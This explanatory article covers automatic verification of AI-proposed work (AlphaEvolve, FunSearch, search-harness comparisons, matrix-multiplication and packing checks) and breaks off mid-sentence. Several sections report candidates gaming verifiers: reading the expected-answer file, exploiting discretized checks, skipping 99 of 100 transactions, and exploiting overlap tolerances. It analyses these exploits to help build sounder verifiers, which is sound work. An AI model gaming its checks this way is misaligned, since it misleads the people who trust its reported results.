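# Accepting AI-proposed discoveries only after automatic verification

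## What the method is and what makes a verifier good

In this method, an AI system proposes a piece of work, which is accepted only if it passes an automatic check. The work may be a mathematical construction, a proof, a change to a program or an engineering design. The check may use a test suite, a proof checker, a measurement or a simulator. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the method produced, among other things, a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources and a new arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions. Confidence in such a result should depend mostly on the check it passed.

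A small invented example includes every part of the method. A team needs a routine that sorts lists of whole numbers, and a language model writes one in a dozen lines. A test program draws 500 lists of twenty random numbers between one and a billion, runs the routine on each, and compares every output with that of the standard library's sorting function. It also flags any run that takes longer than ten milliseconds. If all 500 outputs match and no run is flagged, a script files the routine in the team's code library. Otherwise, the script deletes it.

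The language model here is the proposer, and its routine is a candidate until it has been tested and either accepted or rejected. The test program is the verifier. It encodes a specification, the precise statement of what a candidate must satisfy. Here, the output must equal the sorted input, within the time limit. (A verifier that returned a score, such as the average running time, would be an evaluator.) The acceptance rule determines whether to keep or discard a candidate based on the test results. It is separate from the verifier, since a laxer team could run the same tests and accept 495 matches. The fourth part is the store of accepted work, which many systems also use to generate new proposals. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop in which only top-ranked correct programs go back into the database, and the system draws on that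 database for its next prompts. In such a loop, a program accepted by mistake can affect later proposals.

Now suppose the routine puts the numbers into a set before sorting them. A set holds each value once, so the routine drops repeats and turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The 500 test lists contain 95,000 pairs of numbers, and each pair has one chance in a billion of being equal, so the odds that any test list contains a repeat are roughly one in 10,000. The routine passes, which makes it a false acceptance, a candidate that passes the verifier but does not meet the real goal. A false rejection is the reverse. For example, a correct routine runs while a backup job is slowing the machine, one run takes eleven milliseconds, and the script deletes the routine.

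A false acceptance is usually worse than a false rejection, because it stays in the library and other code comes to depend on it, while the model can replace a rejected proposal by writing another. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, lecture slides from a project that serves automated theorem proving, ranks the errors the same way. It calls a verifier "complete" if it finds every fault and "sound" if it reports only real faults, and it puts completeness first. (Logicians who call a proof checker sound usually mean that it never passes a bad proof, which the slides would call complete.) False rejections can be the worse error where good candidates are very rare, because a loop that produces one right answer a month can't quickly replace one it discards.

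### The argument from cheap checking

Language models are often wrong, but Cook (2024) argues in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that an unreliable source of solutions is good enough when checking a solution is far easier than producing one. In his example from mathematics, a solution to a differential equation may come from a trick or a lucky guess, and substituting it into the equation shows whether it works.

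If each proposal independently has probability p of being right and the verifier never errs, the chance of finding at least one right proposal in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For small p, this is close to 1 − e^(−pk), the form that appears in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026). When p is one in a thousand, the chance is 63% after 1,000 tries and better than 99% after 5,000. Both assumptions matter a lot, because a model that repeats the same mistake gains nothing from more tries, and if the verifier errs, more tries also produce more wrong candidates that pass.

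Factoring shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. RSA-260 is a 260-digit number, the product of two secret primes. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number followed by the words "divides RSA-260". Scientific American covered the event in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the computation took about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor working for a day) over about two weeks and was worth roughly $414,000. Lu used a known algorithm, and AI coding agents helped him write and tune the code.

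Checking Lu's claim takes one division. If the posted number divides RSA-260 without remainder, Lu was right. A reader who prefers to multiply can get the larger factor from Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Either check takes a laptop well under a second. The magazine asked in its subheading whether Lu had really done it with pencil and paper, but the check doesn't depend on how Lu found the factors. Division doesn't show whether the two factors are prime, but quick tests exist for that too.

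Finding factors takes a lot of computation with known methods, but that may change. Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard, and thezvi reports in *AI #197* that the US government and eight large technology firms are urging a rapid move to encryption that would withstand attack by a quantum computer.

Checking an answer can also be harder than producing it. Anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but someone who receives only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it has exactly two. Requiring the factors along with the number solves this problem. Complexity theorists call this added evidence a certificate, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* treats it as what separates tasks with efficient checks from tasks without them. In practice, whoever sets up a loop can often make a hard check easy by requiring the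 proposer to supply its evidence.

Checking a proposal is not always easier than producing it. Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Claims about all cases are also hard to verify. A single failure refutes the claim that a sorting routine works on every list, but no number of successful tests proves it. Similarly, it is usually easy to confirm a reported security hole but hard to confirm that there are none.

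Wei also notes that work done in advance can make checking easier. An answer key does this for a competition problem, and test cases with good coverage do it for a program. The 500 lists, also prepared in advance, make every later candidate easier to check.

When the checker is a language model, the evidence that checking is easier than solving is weaker than it looks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models judge the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. On all but a few problems, the share of steps they judged accurately was higher than the share they had got right. But a judge that approved every step would match the second share without checking anything, because it would agree with the human annotators on exactly the correct steps. A model therefore needs little skill at checking to exceed that share.

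### Five questions to ask of any verifier

A verifier can check the desired property directly or check a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Multiplying two factors is a direct check, and so is comparing the sorted outputs. The ten-millisecond limit is a proxy because the team cares about speed on its own servers with its own data but measures speed on a test machine with random numbers. Nothing steers a search toward what a proxy leaves out. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) make the general point in *Discovery Foundation Models* that no search objective will recover a property its evaluator consistently ignores. They are promoting their own system, but the point doesn't depend on it.

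Verifiers differ in whether they check every case or only a sample. One multiplication fully checks a proposed factorization of RSA-260, but there are infinitely many possible lists, and the harness tries 500. Sometimes a theorem makes a finite set of tests sufficient. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps, and the zero-one principle guarantees that a network which sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list. A network with 16 inputs can therefore be proved correct with 65,536 tests, which a computer finishes almost instantly. A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, which is the attraction of proof checkers such as Lean.

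A verifier's result can be exact or noisy. Multiplying the same numbers gives the same product every time, but repeated measurements of running time or a laboratory quantity vary. Noise can make a verifier accept bad candidates or reject good ones. It does the most harm when candidates can be retried without penalty, because a routine that typically takes 10.5 milliseconds may meet a slightly lower limit on its fifth attempt.

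The total time spent on verification is the time per check multiplied by the number of candidates. Checking a million candidates on one machine takes twelve days at one second each and 38 years at twenty minutes each. A better proposer needs fewer candidates, so each check can take longer. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares two Google DeepMind systems. FunSearch used millions of samples and needed each evaluation to finish within twenty minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and can spend hours on each evaluation.

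A verifier is better the less the proposer can influence it. Lu and his agents cannot change the remainder of a division run on someone else's laptop. The sorting harness is more vulnerable because it runs code that the proposer wrote. If that code runs in the same process as the comparison, it can in principle alter the comparison.

Wei also lists five properties: agreement on what a good solution is, speed, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a graded score. He is concerned with which tasks AI can learn through training, and the list works well for that. But it omits the question about influence, so a task can have all five properties even if any candidate can open the harness's answer file.

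### Three ways a pass can mislead

The specification may be wrong. If the harness had checked only that each output is in ascending order, a routine that always returns an empty list would pass, even though the verifier worked as its builders intended. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the empty list would pass those too. Georgiev and colleagues, who ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, report a similar problem in which the optimizer sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions they wanted to avoid, and they needed a cleverer verifier to stop it. Someone has to find what is missing from the specification, which can be slow. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most, while *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the same system, describes many months of work to uncover hidden constraints before the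 search headed for valid solutions. The two accounts are probably compatible, because setting up a first run is much quicker than learning over many runs what the specification left out.

The verifier can also err when the specification is right. The routine that dropped repeated numbers violated its specification, but the harness missed the fault because no test list contained a repeat. A bug in the comparison code or a lucky timing would have had the same effect. Better checking does help with this kind of error, since a single list with a repeated number would have caught the fault.

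The third possibility is that the candidate exploits the verifier. Suppose the harness keeps the expected outputs in a file, and a routine returns the answers it reads there. It scores 500 out of 500 even though it can't sort. This can happen without the model intending to cheat, because selection is enough. The routine that dropped repeats passed by accident, and the next wrong routine would probably fail. But a search that keeps whatever scores well and writes variations on it will return to a flaw once it has found one, so candidates that exploit the flaw can fill the store even if a random wrong candidate would almost never hit it. Georgiev and colleagues observed this "cheating phenomenon". One source was verifiers that replaced a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a discrete version. Extra tests of the same kind may only give the search more to exploit,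 so the remedy is to fix the flaw, for instance by running the candidate where it has no access to the answers. In practice, this problem is hard to distinguish from a wrong specification, because a search finds gaps in the specification as readily as flaws in the code.

### Where the method comes from

The method is older than language models. Generate-and-test, in which one part of a program produces possible answers and another rejects those that fail, is among the oldest methods in artificial intelligence. Genetic programming, which John Koza's work made widely known in the early 1990s, builds each new generation of programs from those that scored well. In 2009 Westley Weimer and colleagues applied this to faulty software with GenProg, which altered a program until it passed its tests. Later systems used language models to make the alterations. Google DeepMind dates its first demonstration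 of this, with FunSearch, to 2023, and AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. According to Georgiev and colleagues, language models improved the quality of the edits. Earlier systems relied largely on random changes, whereas a language model starts from code that already scores well and uses the logic of that code, and any advice from the user, to write a variation that has some chance of working.

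## Building the search loop around an evaluator

The sorting loop judged each routine on its own. A search loop also uses the results to decide what to try next, so it works best with an evaluator, whose scores show which failures came close. The main example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which builds on the FunSearch system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

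### One pass through AlphaEvolve

The user writes a Python function called `evaluate`, which runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers for AlphaEvolve to maximize. For mathematical problems, this function is usually short. For example, in a search for large graphs with a certain property, it calls the candidate to generate a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. For other problems, it may train a machine-learning model and return its accuracy.

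The user also supplies a starting program, with comment lines around the blocks that the language model may change. The code outside these blocks stays fixed and connects them to `evaluate`. The starting program has to run, but its functions can be as crude as a single line that returns a constant. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* also lists a plain-language description of the problem, which goes into the prompt.

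In each cycle, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program and a few other programs, called "inspirations", from its database. It builds a prompt from their code and scores, plus instructions and any background the user provided. A language model replies with a diff, a list of edits that each quote a piece of the parent's code and give its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs `evaluate` on the resulting child program, and stores promising children with their scores. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large volume of quick proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

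Evaluation is often the slowest step, and an evaluation cascade saves time. The user orders the tests from easy to hard, and a candidate advances only if it has done well enough in every earlier stage. Users can also have a language model grade a property that is hard to express in code, such as simplicity. They can add the grade to the scores or discard programs that fall short, but acceptance then depends partly on grades that can be wrong.

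If the database kept only the best program, every new candidate would be a variation on it. Two older techniques keep the database varied. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by some feature other than the main score and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. An island model runs several populations separately, so that one early success can't take over all of them. Smith (2026) reports in *The Little Scientist* that FunSearch periodically removed the weakest islands and restarted them with programs from the surviving ones. Google DeepMind says a combination of the two techniques inspired AlphaEvolve's database.

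This example follows one generation, with invented scores. The task is to fit 26 circles into a square of side one so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each island in the database has three cells, for programs under 50 lines, from 50 to 150 lines, and over 150 lines. On one island, the short cell holds a program scoring 2.41, the middle cell holds one scoring 2.52, and the long cell is empty. The first stage of the cascade runs a child program for ten seconds and requires a packing with no overlaps and a sum of at least 2.30. The second stage runs it for 1,000 seconds and records the final score.

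The loop draws the 2.52 program as the parent and the 2.41 program as an inspiration, and the model answers the prompt three times. One child produces overlapping circles and fails after ten seconds. Another changes the parent's step size, scores 2.54 and replaces the parent in the middle cell. The third adds a routine that swaps pairs of circles, which brings it to 170 lines. It scores only 2.50, but the loop keeps it because the long cell is empty. A rule that kept only the best program would have deleted it, and no later edit could have improved it.

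If 70 of every 100 children fail in the first stage, the cascade cuts the evaluation time per hundred from 100,000 seconds to 31,000. It also wrongly rejects some programs, because one that starts slowly might score 2.20 after ten seconds and 2.60 after 1,000.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind compares the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
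| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Model outputs needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time for one evaluation | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Scores optimized | One | Several at once |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, background and feedback |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Benefits from the strongest available |

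Smith estimates that one FunSearch result took two million programs and $800 to $1,400 of cloud computing, which is less than a tenth of a cent per program. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours on a single candidate. Using several scores instead of one helped even when users cared about only one. Google DeepMind suggests that programs that excel at different things give the model more varied examples to work from.

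AlphaEvolve's developers tested which parts of the system matter by removing them one at a time on two tasks: finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In the "no evolution" version, the model received the same starting program every time. Another version left the background out of the prompt. On the matrix task, they also tried a version with only a small model, one that could change only a single function, and one without the step in which the model improves its own instructions. Averaged over three runs, the full system did better than every reduced version.

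These tests show that building on earlier programs helps, but not that islands or MAP-Elites help, because the "no evolution" version removes much more than those two techniques. A loop that always edited its best program so far might have done just as well as the full system.

### How much the search machinery matters

Three studies from 2026 compare elaborate search methods with simpler ones or with each other. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two very simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without errors, and asks for the next batch. Neither favours high-scoring programs when it builds a prompt. Because AlphaEvolve is not public, the paper compares these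 methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, the same minimal prompt and a budget of $20 per problem.

The batch method beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling won two, tied two and lost five. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so small differences mean little. On low budgets, all three methods fell well short of AlphaEvolve on the kissing number in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so the gap doesn't show that its search method was better. In a separate test on ten programming contests, where each method could generate 50 programs per problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

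*CodeEvolve* (2025), however, suggests that at least some search machinery helps. Its open, island-based system did better than ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve (an open reimplementation of AlphaEvolve) on six of nine problems at matched budgets. But those two systems are also elaborate, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of the three beats plain sampling.

In the largest of these studies, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 harnesses, meaning sets of rules for choosing which program to edit next and how to spend the budget. They started with a baseline that always edits the best program so far, then added the components of OpenEvolve step by step, and separately those of TTT-Discover, which uses a form of tree search. The tests covered all twelve pairings of four models with three mathematical problems, and every run within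 a pairing had the same number of model outputs. The experiment used more than 3.1 million outputs in total.

The comparison used resampling to estimate how often each harness's best of five runs would beat the best of five baseline runs on at least seven of the twelve combinations. The top harness differs from the baseline only in that 20% of the time it edits a random earlier program instead of the best one. It won in 91.4% of the resampled comparisons, and the full OpenEvolve recipe came last with 3.3%.

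No harness was significantly better than the baseline across the twelve combinations. The top result had a p-value of 0.023 on its own and 0.678 after correction for the number of tests. If 30 harnesses were all equal to the baseline, chance would produce an average of about 0.7 results that extreme (30 × 0.023). Search rules may still matter, because five runs can miss a moderate improvement and the models were all open ones with at most 120 billion parameters. But the result is a reason to test any added islands or archives against the greedy baseline on the problem at hand.

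Even in a fair comparison, the winner can depend on the budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve and two newer strategies, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. Each strategy had 40 independent runs, called seeds, of 200 iterations. From the logs, they calculated the expected best score for every smaller number of seeds and iterations. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data between cloud regions cheaply, EvoX came last with one seed and first with forty, while OpenEvolve fell from second to last. Papers in this field often report a single run, so they could identify the wrong strategy as the best.

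One lucky run can decide the forty-seed ranking, because only forty seeds exist and each strategy's score is therefore its best recorded run. On a task about scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve's huge lead came from an evaluation hack that skipped 99 of the 100 transactions. Still, a ranking that depends so much on the number of seeds can't be based on just one seed.

### What verifier feedback adds

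Search rules determine which earlier work the model sees. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) studied how much the model also gains from seeing the verifier's results. Their test problem, from numerical analysis, was finding mimetic operators, which are formulas for solving differential equations on a grid that preserve properties of the original equations, such as conservation laws.

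The language models proposed only the structure of an operator, for example how many grid points each formula near the boundary should use. An ordinary optimization program then calculated the coefficients, and a separate verifier tested the algebra, the stability properties and the accuracy on sample equations. An operator that failed even one identity was rejected, however good its other scores were. The table gives the results of all 1,200 attempts.

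| Source of the proposals | Attempts | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, full metrics | 120 | 66 | 55.0% |
| Language model, archive of varied candidates | 120 | 64 | 53.3% |
| Sampling rule based on expert knowledge | 240 | 120 | 50.0% |
| Language model, structure only | 120 | 32 | 26.7% |
| Small statistical model | 240 | 57 | 23.8% |
| Language model, no archive | 120 | 20 | 16.7% |
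| Uniform random search | 240 | 32 | 13.3% |

When the language models received full metrics, their proposals passed four times as often as random ones. When they received only structural information, or had no archive of earlier attempts, their pass rate was not significantly higher than that of random search after correction for multiple tests. Full metrics made the prompts longer but still yielded more accepted programs per million tokens, 85 compared with 46 for structural information only.

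This is a gain in yield, the share of proposals that pass. An expert's sampling rule reached 50% without a language model, so the gain doesn't show that the models search better than an expert. The study also measured how quickly each method's best result improved over its first twelve attempts, and only the expert rule was significantly ahead of random search. The best single operator came from the structure-only version, despite its low yield. For someone who needs one excellent design and can accept many rejections, the best results matter as well as the pass rates.

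The versions compared also differed in the schedule that assigned models to roles, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. In a randomized test within the study, the system sometimes responded to a failed proposal by offering the model a diagnosis and a chance to repair the program. The verifier accepted 20 of 42 repaired proposals and 25 of 55 fresh ones, which is practically the same rate. Repairs probably did no better because 637 of the 638 infeasible programs with an identified cause broke a condition on the operator as a whole, which a small local repair can't usually fix.

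### Letting a coding agent direct the search

In AlphaEvolve, a fixed procedure chooses which programs go into the prompt. Vesper, a 2026 system, gives coding agents access to the database but still picks the parent for them. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, October 2026) lets the agent choose the parent too. The agent decides which earlier attempts to look up, runs its own experiments in a sandbox, and submits a candidate when it is ready.

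A graph database records every idea, candidate and lesson, and the links between them. The agent can apply the MAP-Elites rule with a single query for the best candidate under each idea, or follow a different rule. A server runs the evaluator outside the sandbox, where the agent can't tamper with it, and returns the score with a short message about the state of the search. When the agent has stalled, or when rereading its long context costs too much, it writes down what it has learned and ends the session. A fresh session then continues with the same database.

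The best evidence for this design comes from a task to write a program that uses as few cycles as possible on a simulated processor. All systems used Claude Opus 5. AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles for $25, while the best of the four other systems reached 1,098 for $118. On eleven other tasks, with at most 100 submissions per run, AgentDiscover had the best score on seven and tied for best on four. That comparison is less even because AgentDiscover's agent can test programs before submitting one, so 100 submissions may involve far more trials than 100 candidates from a system that scores every proposal.

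Each of these results comes from a single run, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't compare AgentDiscover with plain sampling or a greedy loop, the two methods that did well in the earlier studies. The gains may come from the agent's choice of what to revisit or from its freedom to experiment before it submits.

A more controlled test measured the effect of advice from a second agent, which reads the transcripts of earlier sessions and writes guidance for the next one. The researchers copied the state of a run, gave guidance to the copy, and let both versions continue. Across 15 pairs, the guided version beat the previous best score within two candidates 73% of the time, compared with 33% for the unguided version. After two more rounds, the guided version was ahead in ten pairs, level in two and behind in three. But the adviser was Claude Opus 4.6 and the searching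 agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so part of the gain may come from the adviser being a stronger model.

Smith obtained a much less favourable result for agents that follow a prescribed method. His system, described in a paper last updated in November 2026, made an agent follow the scientific method: state a hypothesis, predict a score, write code, test it, and compare the result with the prediction. When progress stopped, a second agent suggested a new way to see the problem. The task was to find short DNA patterns where proteins bind. The system wrote an algorithm that scored 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool.

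He then ran a preregistered test of whether the method was responsible for the result. Seven of ten versions of the loop failed to beat a procedure that drew independent programs from the same model and kept the best. The full system scored below that procedure and used seven to eight times as many tokens. On a held-out check with other genomic data, the best program from a loop and the best independent one differed by no more than 0.002.

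Smith concludes that this kind of research consists of sampling, selection and remixing, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from one problem. His best version was still a loop, in which the model saw the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. The prescribed sequence of steps around that loop failed. That failure is compatible with AgentDiscover's results, since its agent can choose and change its own procedure.

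### Choices for a builder

The designer first chooses whether to evolve the answer itself, a function that constructs it, or a program that searches for it. Google DeepMind suspects that constructor functions suit highly symmetric answers, which short code can describe, and that search programs suit irregular ones. On many of its mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs, each with a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. The final answer often came from a series of different programs.

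The formulation of the problem can matter more than the search algorithm. One of the nine problems in the study by Gideoni and colleagues is to find the lowest possible bound in a question about functions and their Fourier transforms. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 at the same cost of $20, an improvement more than ten times as large. Hints in the prompt matter too. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve found its best published result in all three runs with expert hints and in one of three without them. A builder should probably try several formulations before trying several search algorithms, and check that each new one still describes the intended problem.

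The evidence on how much feedback to put in the prompt is mixed. Full metrics helped with the mimetic operators and background helped AlphaEvolve, but the best version in Smith's study had very little in its prompt. It is reasonable to start with the parent program and its scores on separate test cases, and to add more only if that improves results across repeated runs. The results of a held-out check should never go into the prompt, because the search would start to fit them.

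The budget has to be split between the number of independent runs and the length of each run, and no split works everywhere. On one scheduling task, at about a tenth of their full budget, Oved and colleagues found that EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. They know of no way to predict the best split without trying several.

A builder can avoid choosing a harness in advance by starting many runs and stopping the weak ones. Gupta and colleagues found that scores after a tenth of a run poorly predicted the final ranking, with rank correlations between 0 and 0.47. Halfway through, the correlation was above 0.7 in eleven of their twelve combinations. Their best schedule starts twelve runs with different harnesses, keeps five after a quarter of the run, two at the halfway point and one after three quarters, which adds up to the equivalent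 of five full runs.

In simulations based on the recorded runs, the schedule scored 85.75% on average, compared with 84.35% for five full runs of the greedy baseline. Nearly nine tenths of that gain came from one of the three problems, which involves placing points in a triangle so that they avoid forming small triangles. On the other two problems, five greedy runs did almost as well with a simpler setup.

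When scores are noisy, part of the budget should go to retesting the leading candidates. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for scaffolds, which are fixed sequences of model calls, to answer competition mathematics questions. The searches selected scaffolds using only about 100 answers each, and the winners lost more than 10% in accuracy on new questions. Simple majority voting lost about 5%, so the difficulty of the new questions explains only part of the drop. The researchers recommend giving every scaffold a short test, then retesting the best 20% with more repetitions. They estimate that this cascade costs half as much as giving every scaffold the long test.

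## Checking a mathematical construction exactly

Retesting is unnecessary when the candidate is a mathematical object that a program can check exactly. For example, the differences between members of the set {0, 1, 4, 6} cover every whole number from 1 to 6: 1 − 0, 6 − 4, 4 − 1, 4 − 0, 6 − 1 and 6 − 0. Mathematicians call such a set a difference basis and measure its economy by dividing the square of its size by the highest number covered, here 16/6 or about 2.667. The lowest possible ratio is unknown. The previous record was a set of 128 numbers that covers everything up to 6,166, for a ratio of 2.6571. After Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the code for a classical family of such sets, it found a set with a ratio of 2.6390.

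Anyone who doubts the new record can subtract every pair and mark off the differences. The check uses only whole numbers and, as with the factors of RSA-260, doesn't depend on how anyone found the set. Constructions are the easiest case because the claim is that an object with certain properties exists, and the object itself is the evidence. The same is true of a packing, a graph or a scheme for multiplying matrices. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), a benchmark of hard discovery problems, also checks every submission with a deterministic verifier.

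Even a weak model can sometimes propose a construction that improves on a published result. On one problem about functions, Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run their cheapest model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. On a harder problem about finite geometry, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

### The matrix multiplication check

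The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices, A and B, takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a scheme that takes seven. Each of his seven products multiplies a combination of entries of A by a combination of entries of B, and each entry of the answer is a combination of the products. Two of the seven are

M₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and M₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

The top-right entry of the answer should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's scheme computes it as M₃ + M₅. The unwanted term a₁₁b₂₂ cancels because it appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign.

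A full check does this for every term. There are 16 ways to pair an entry of A with an entry of B, and each pair must have the right coefficient in each of the four answer entries, which makes 64 equations. Let uᵢₖ and vⱼₖ be the coefficients of the i-th entry of A and the j-th entry of B in product k, and let wₗₖ be the coefficient of product k in answer entry l. The scheme is correct exactly when

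Σₖ uᵢₖ vⱼₖ wₗₖ = Tᵢⱼₗ for every i, j and l,

where Tᵢⱼₗ is 1 if aᵢbⱼ belongs in answer entry l and 0 if it does not. The three-dimensional table T is called a tensor, and each product contributes one "rank-one" term to the sum. For 4×4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. A scheme with 48 products needs about 400,000 small multiplications to check, which is trivial for a computer. The equations contain only the scheme's coefficients, so this finite check proves that the scheme works for every pair of matrices.

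The difficulty is that the search doesn't produce exact numbers. AlphaEvolve started from a program that adjusts the coefficients little by little to reduce the total error in the equations. Such a program might stop at 0.49998, with an error close to zero but not equal to it, and a tiny error doesn't guarantee that an exact solution is nearby. A simpler case from algebra shows why. The expression

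((x + εy)³ − x³)/ε

equals 3x²y plus an error of 3εxy² + ε²y³. Making ε smaller brings the error as close to zero as anyone likes, but no combination of two cubes ever equals 3x²y exactly. Tensors have near misses of the same kind.

Google DeepMind's evaluator therefore rounds each coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer when it scores a scheme. Computers store halves exactly, so the sums contain no rounding error, and the scheme either satisfies all the equations or fails. Prompted to write programs that produce near-integer coefficients, AlphaEvolve added a penalty for coefficients far from an integer or half-integer.

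Rounding can also cause false rejections, because a correct scheme may need thirds or square roots. AlphaEvolve's best scheme for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×9 matrix used 108 multiplications, although a scheme with 104 was already known. The older scheme's coefficients may be unavoidably irrational, a question raised in the title of the paper that presented it. If they are, an evaluator that rounds to halves could never accept the scheme. The shortfall may instead be due to a lack of memory, since Google DeepMind reports that its programs often ran out of memory on larger sizes.

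### The 48-multiplication result

One way to multiply two 4×4 matrices is to split each into four blocks and apply Strassen's scheme twice, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that takes 48, which Google DeepMind describes as the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. When these schemes are applied recursively to larger matrices, the number of operations grows as the matrix size to the power 2.807 with 49 multiplications and 2.792 with 48.

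The scheme uses complex numbers, and one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so it saves nothing on a single pair of small real matrices. An earlier system had already reached 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. According to a footnote in the white paper, other algorithms for 4×4 matrices use fewer than 49 multiplications, but they don't correspond to decompositions of the tensor and can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. Such methods typically rely on ab being equal to ba, which isn't generally true when a and b are blocks of a matrix.

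In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed one of these limits, the need for complex numbers, by transforming AlphaEvolve's scheme into one with rational coefficients.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known number of multiplications on 38 of the 54 matrix sizes it tried, improved it on 14 and fell short on two. The tensor check confirms that each scheme is correct and how many multiplications it uses, but not that it is new. Checking novelty requires a literature search, which is much less reliable than arithmetic. For one of the 14 improvements, a scheme with 90 multiplications for 4×5 and 5×6 matrices, Google DeepMind notes that another group had independently found the same number.

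Google DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems from other parts of mathematics, starting every run from a simple or random construction. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of the problems, improved it on about 20%, and did worse on about 5%. Many of the matched records are probably already optimal, so a match may be the best possible result. Most of the new results were on problems that the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao had suggested and helped to formulate, so the success rate on problems picked at random could be much lower.

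### How a tolerance turns into a record

Packings are harder to check than multiplication schemes because their coordinates are rarely round numbers. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so two circles that touch exactly may seem to overlap slightly. Many evaluators therefore allow a small overlap.

In the earlier task of packing 26 circles into a square, the score is the sum of the radii. If the evaluator allows each pair of circles to overlap by 0.000001, and each circle to cross a wall by the same amount, then every radius in a valid packing can be enlarged by 0.0000005. Circles that used to touch now overlap by 0.000001, which still passes. The sum grows by 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013, although the arrangement is no better. An optimizer maximizing the sum will tend to use the full tolerance.

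How much this matters depends on the gap between records, which varies enormously.

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve (2025) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hexagons in a larger hexagon, outer side length | 4.000 | 3.942 | 0.058 |
| 26 circles in a square, sum of radii | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | 0.0018 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem, upper bound | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.000003 |

The improvement on the 26 circles is about 140 times what the tolerance could produce. But a later claimed improvement of 0.00001 over 2.6358 could come entirely from overlapping circles. In the minimum overlap problem, which concerns functions rather than circles, the improvement is only 0.000003, so an error the size of the one in the circle example would be four times as large as the whole improvement.

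### How searches exploited lenient checks

In the study by Georgiev and colleagues, the clearest exploit came from the first problem they attempted. The task was to find a function f for which the overlap between f and a shifted copy of itself,

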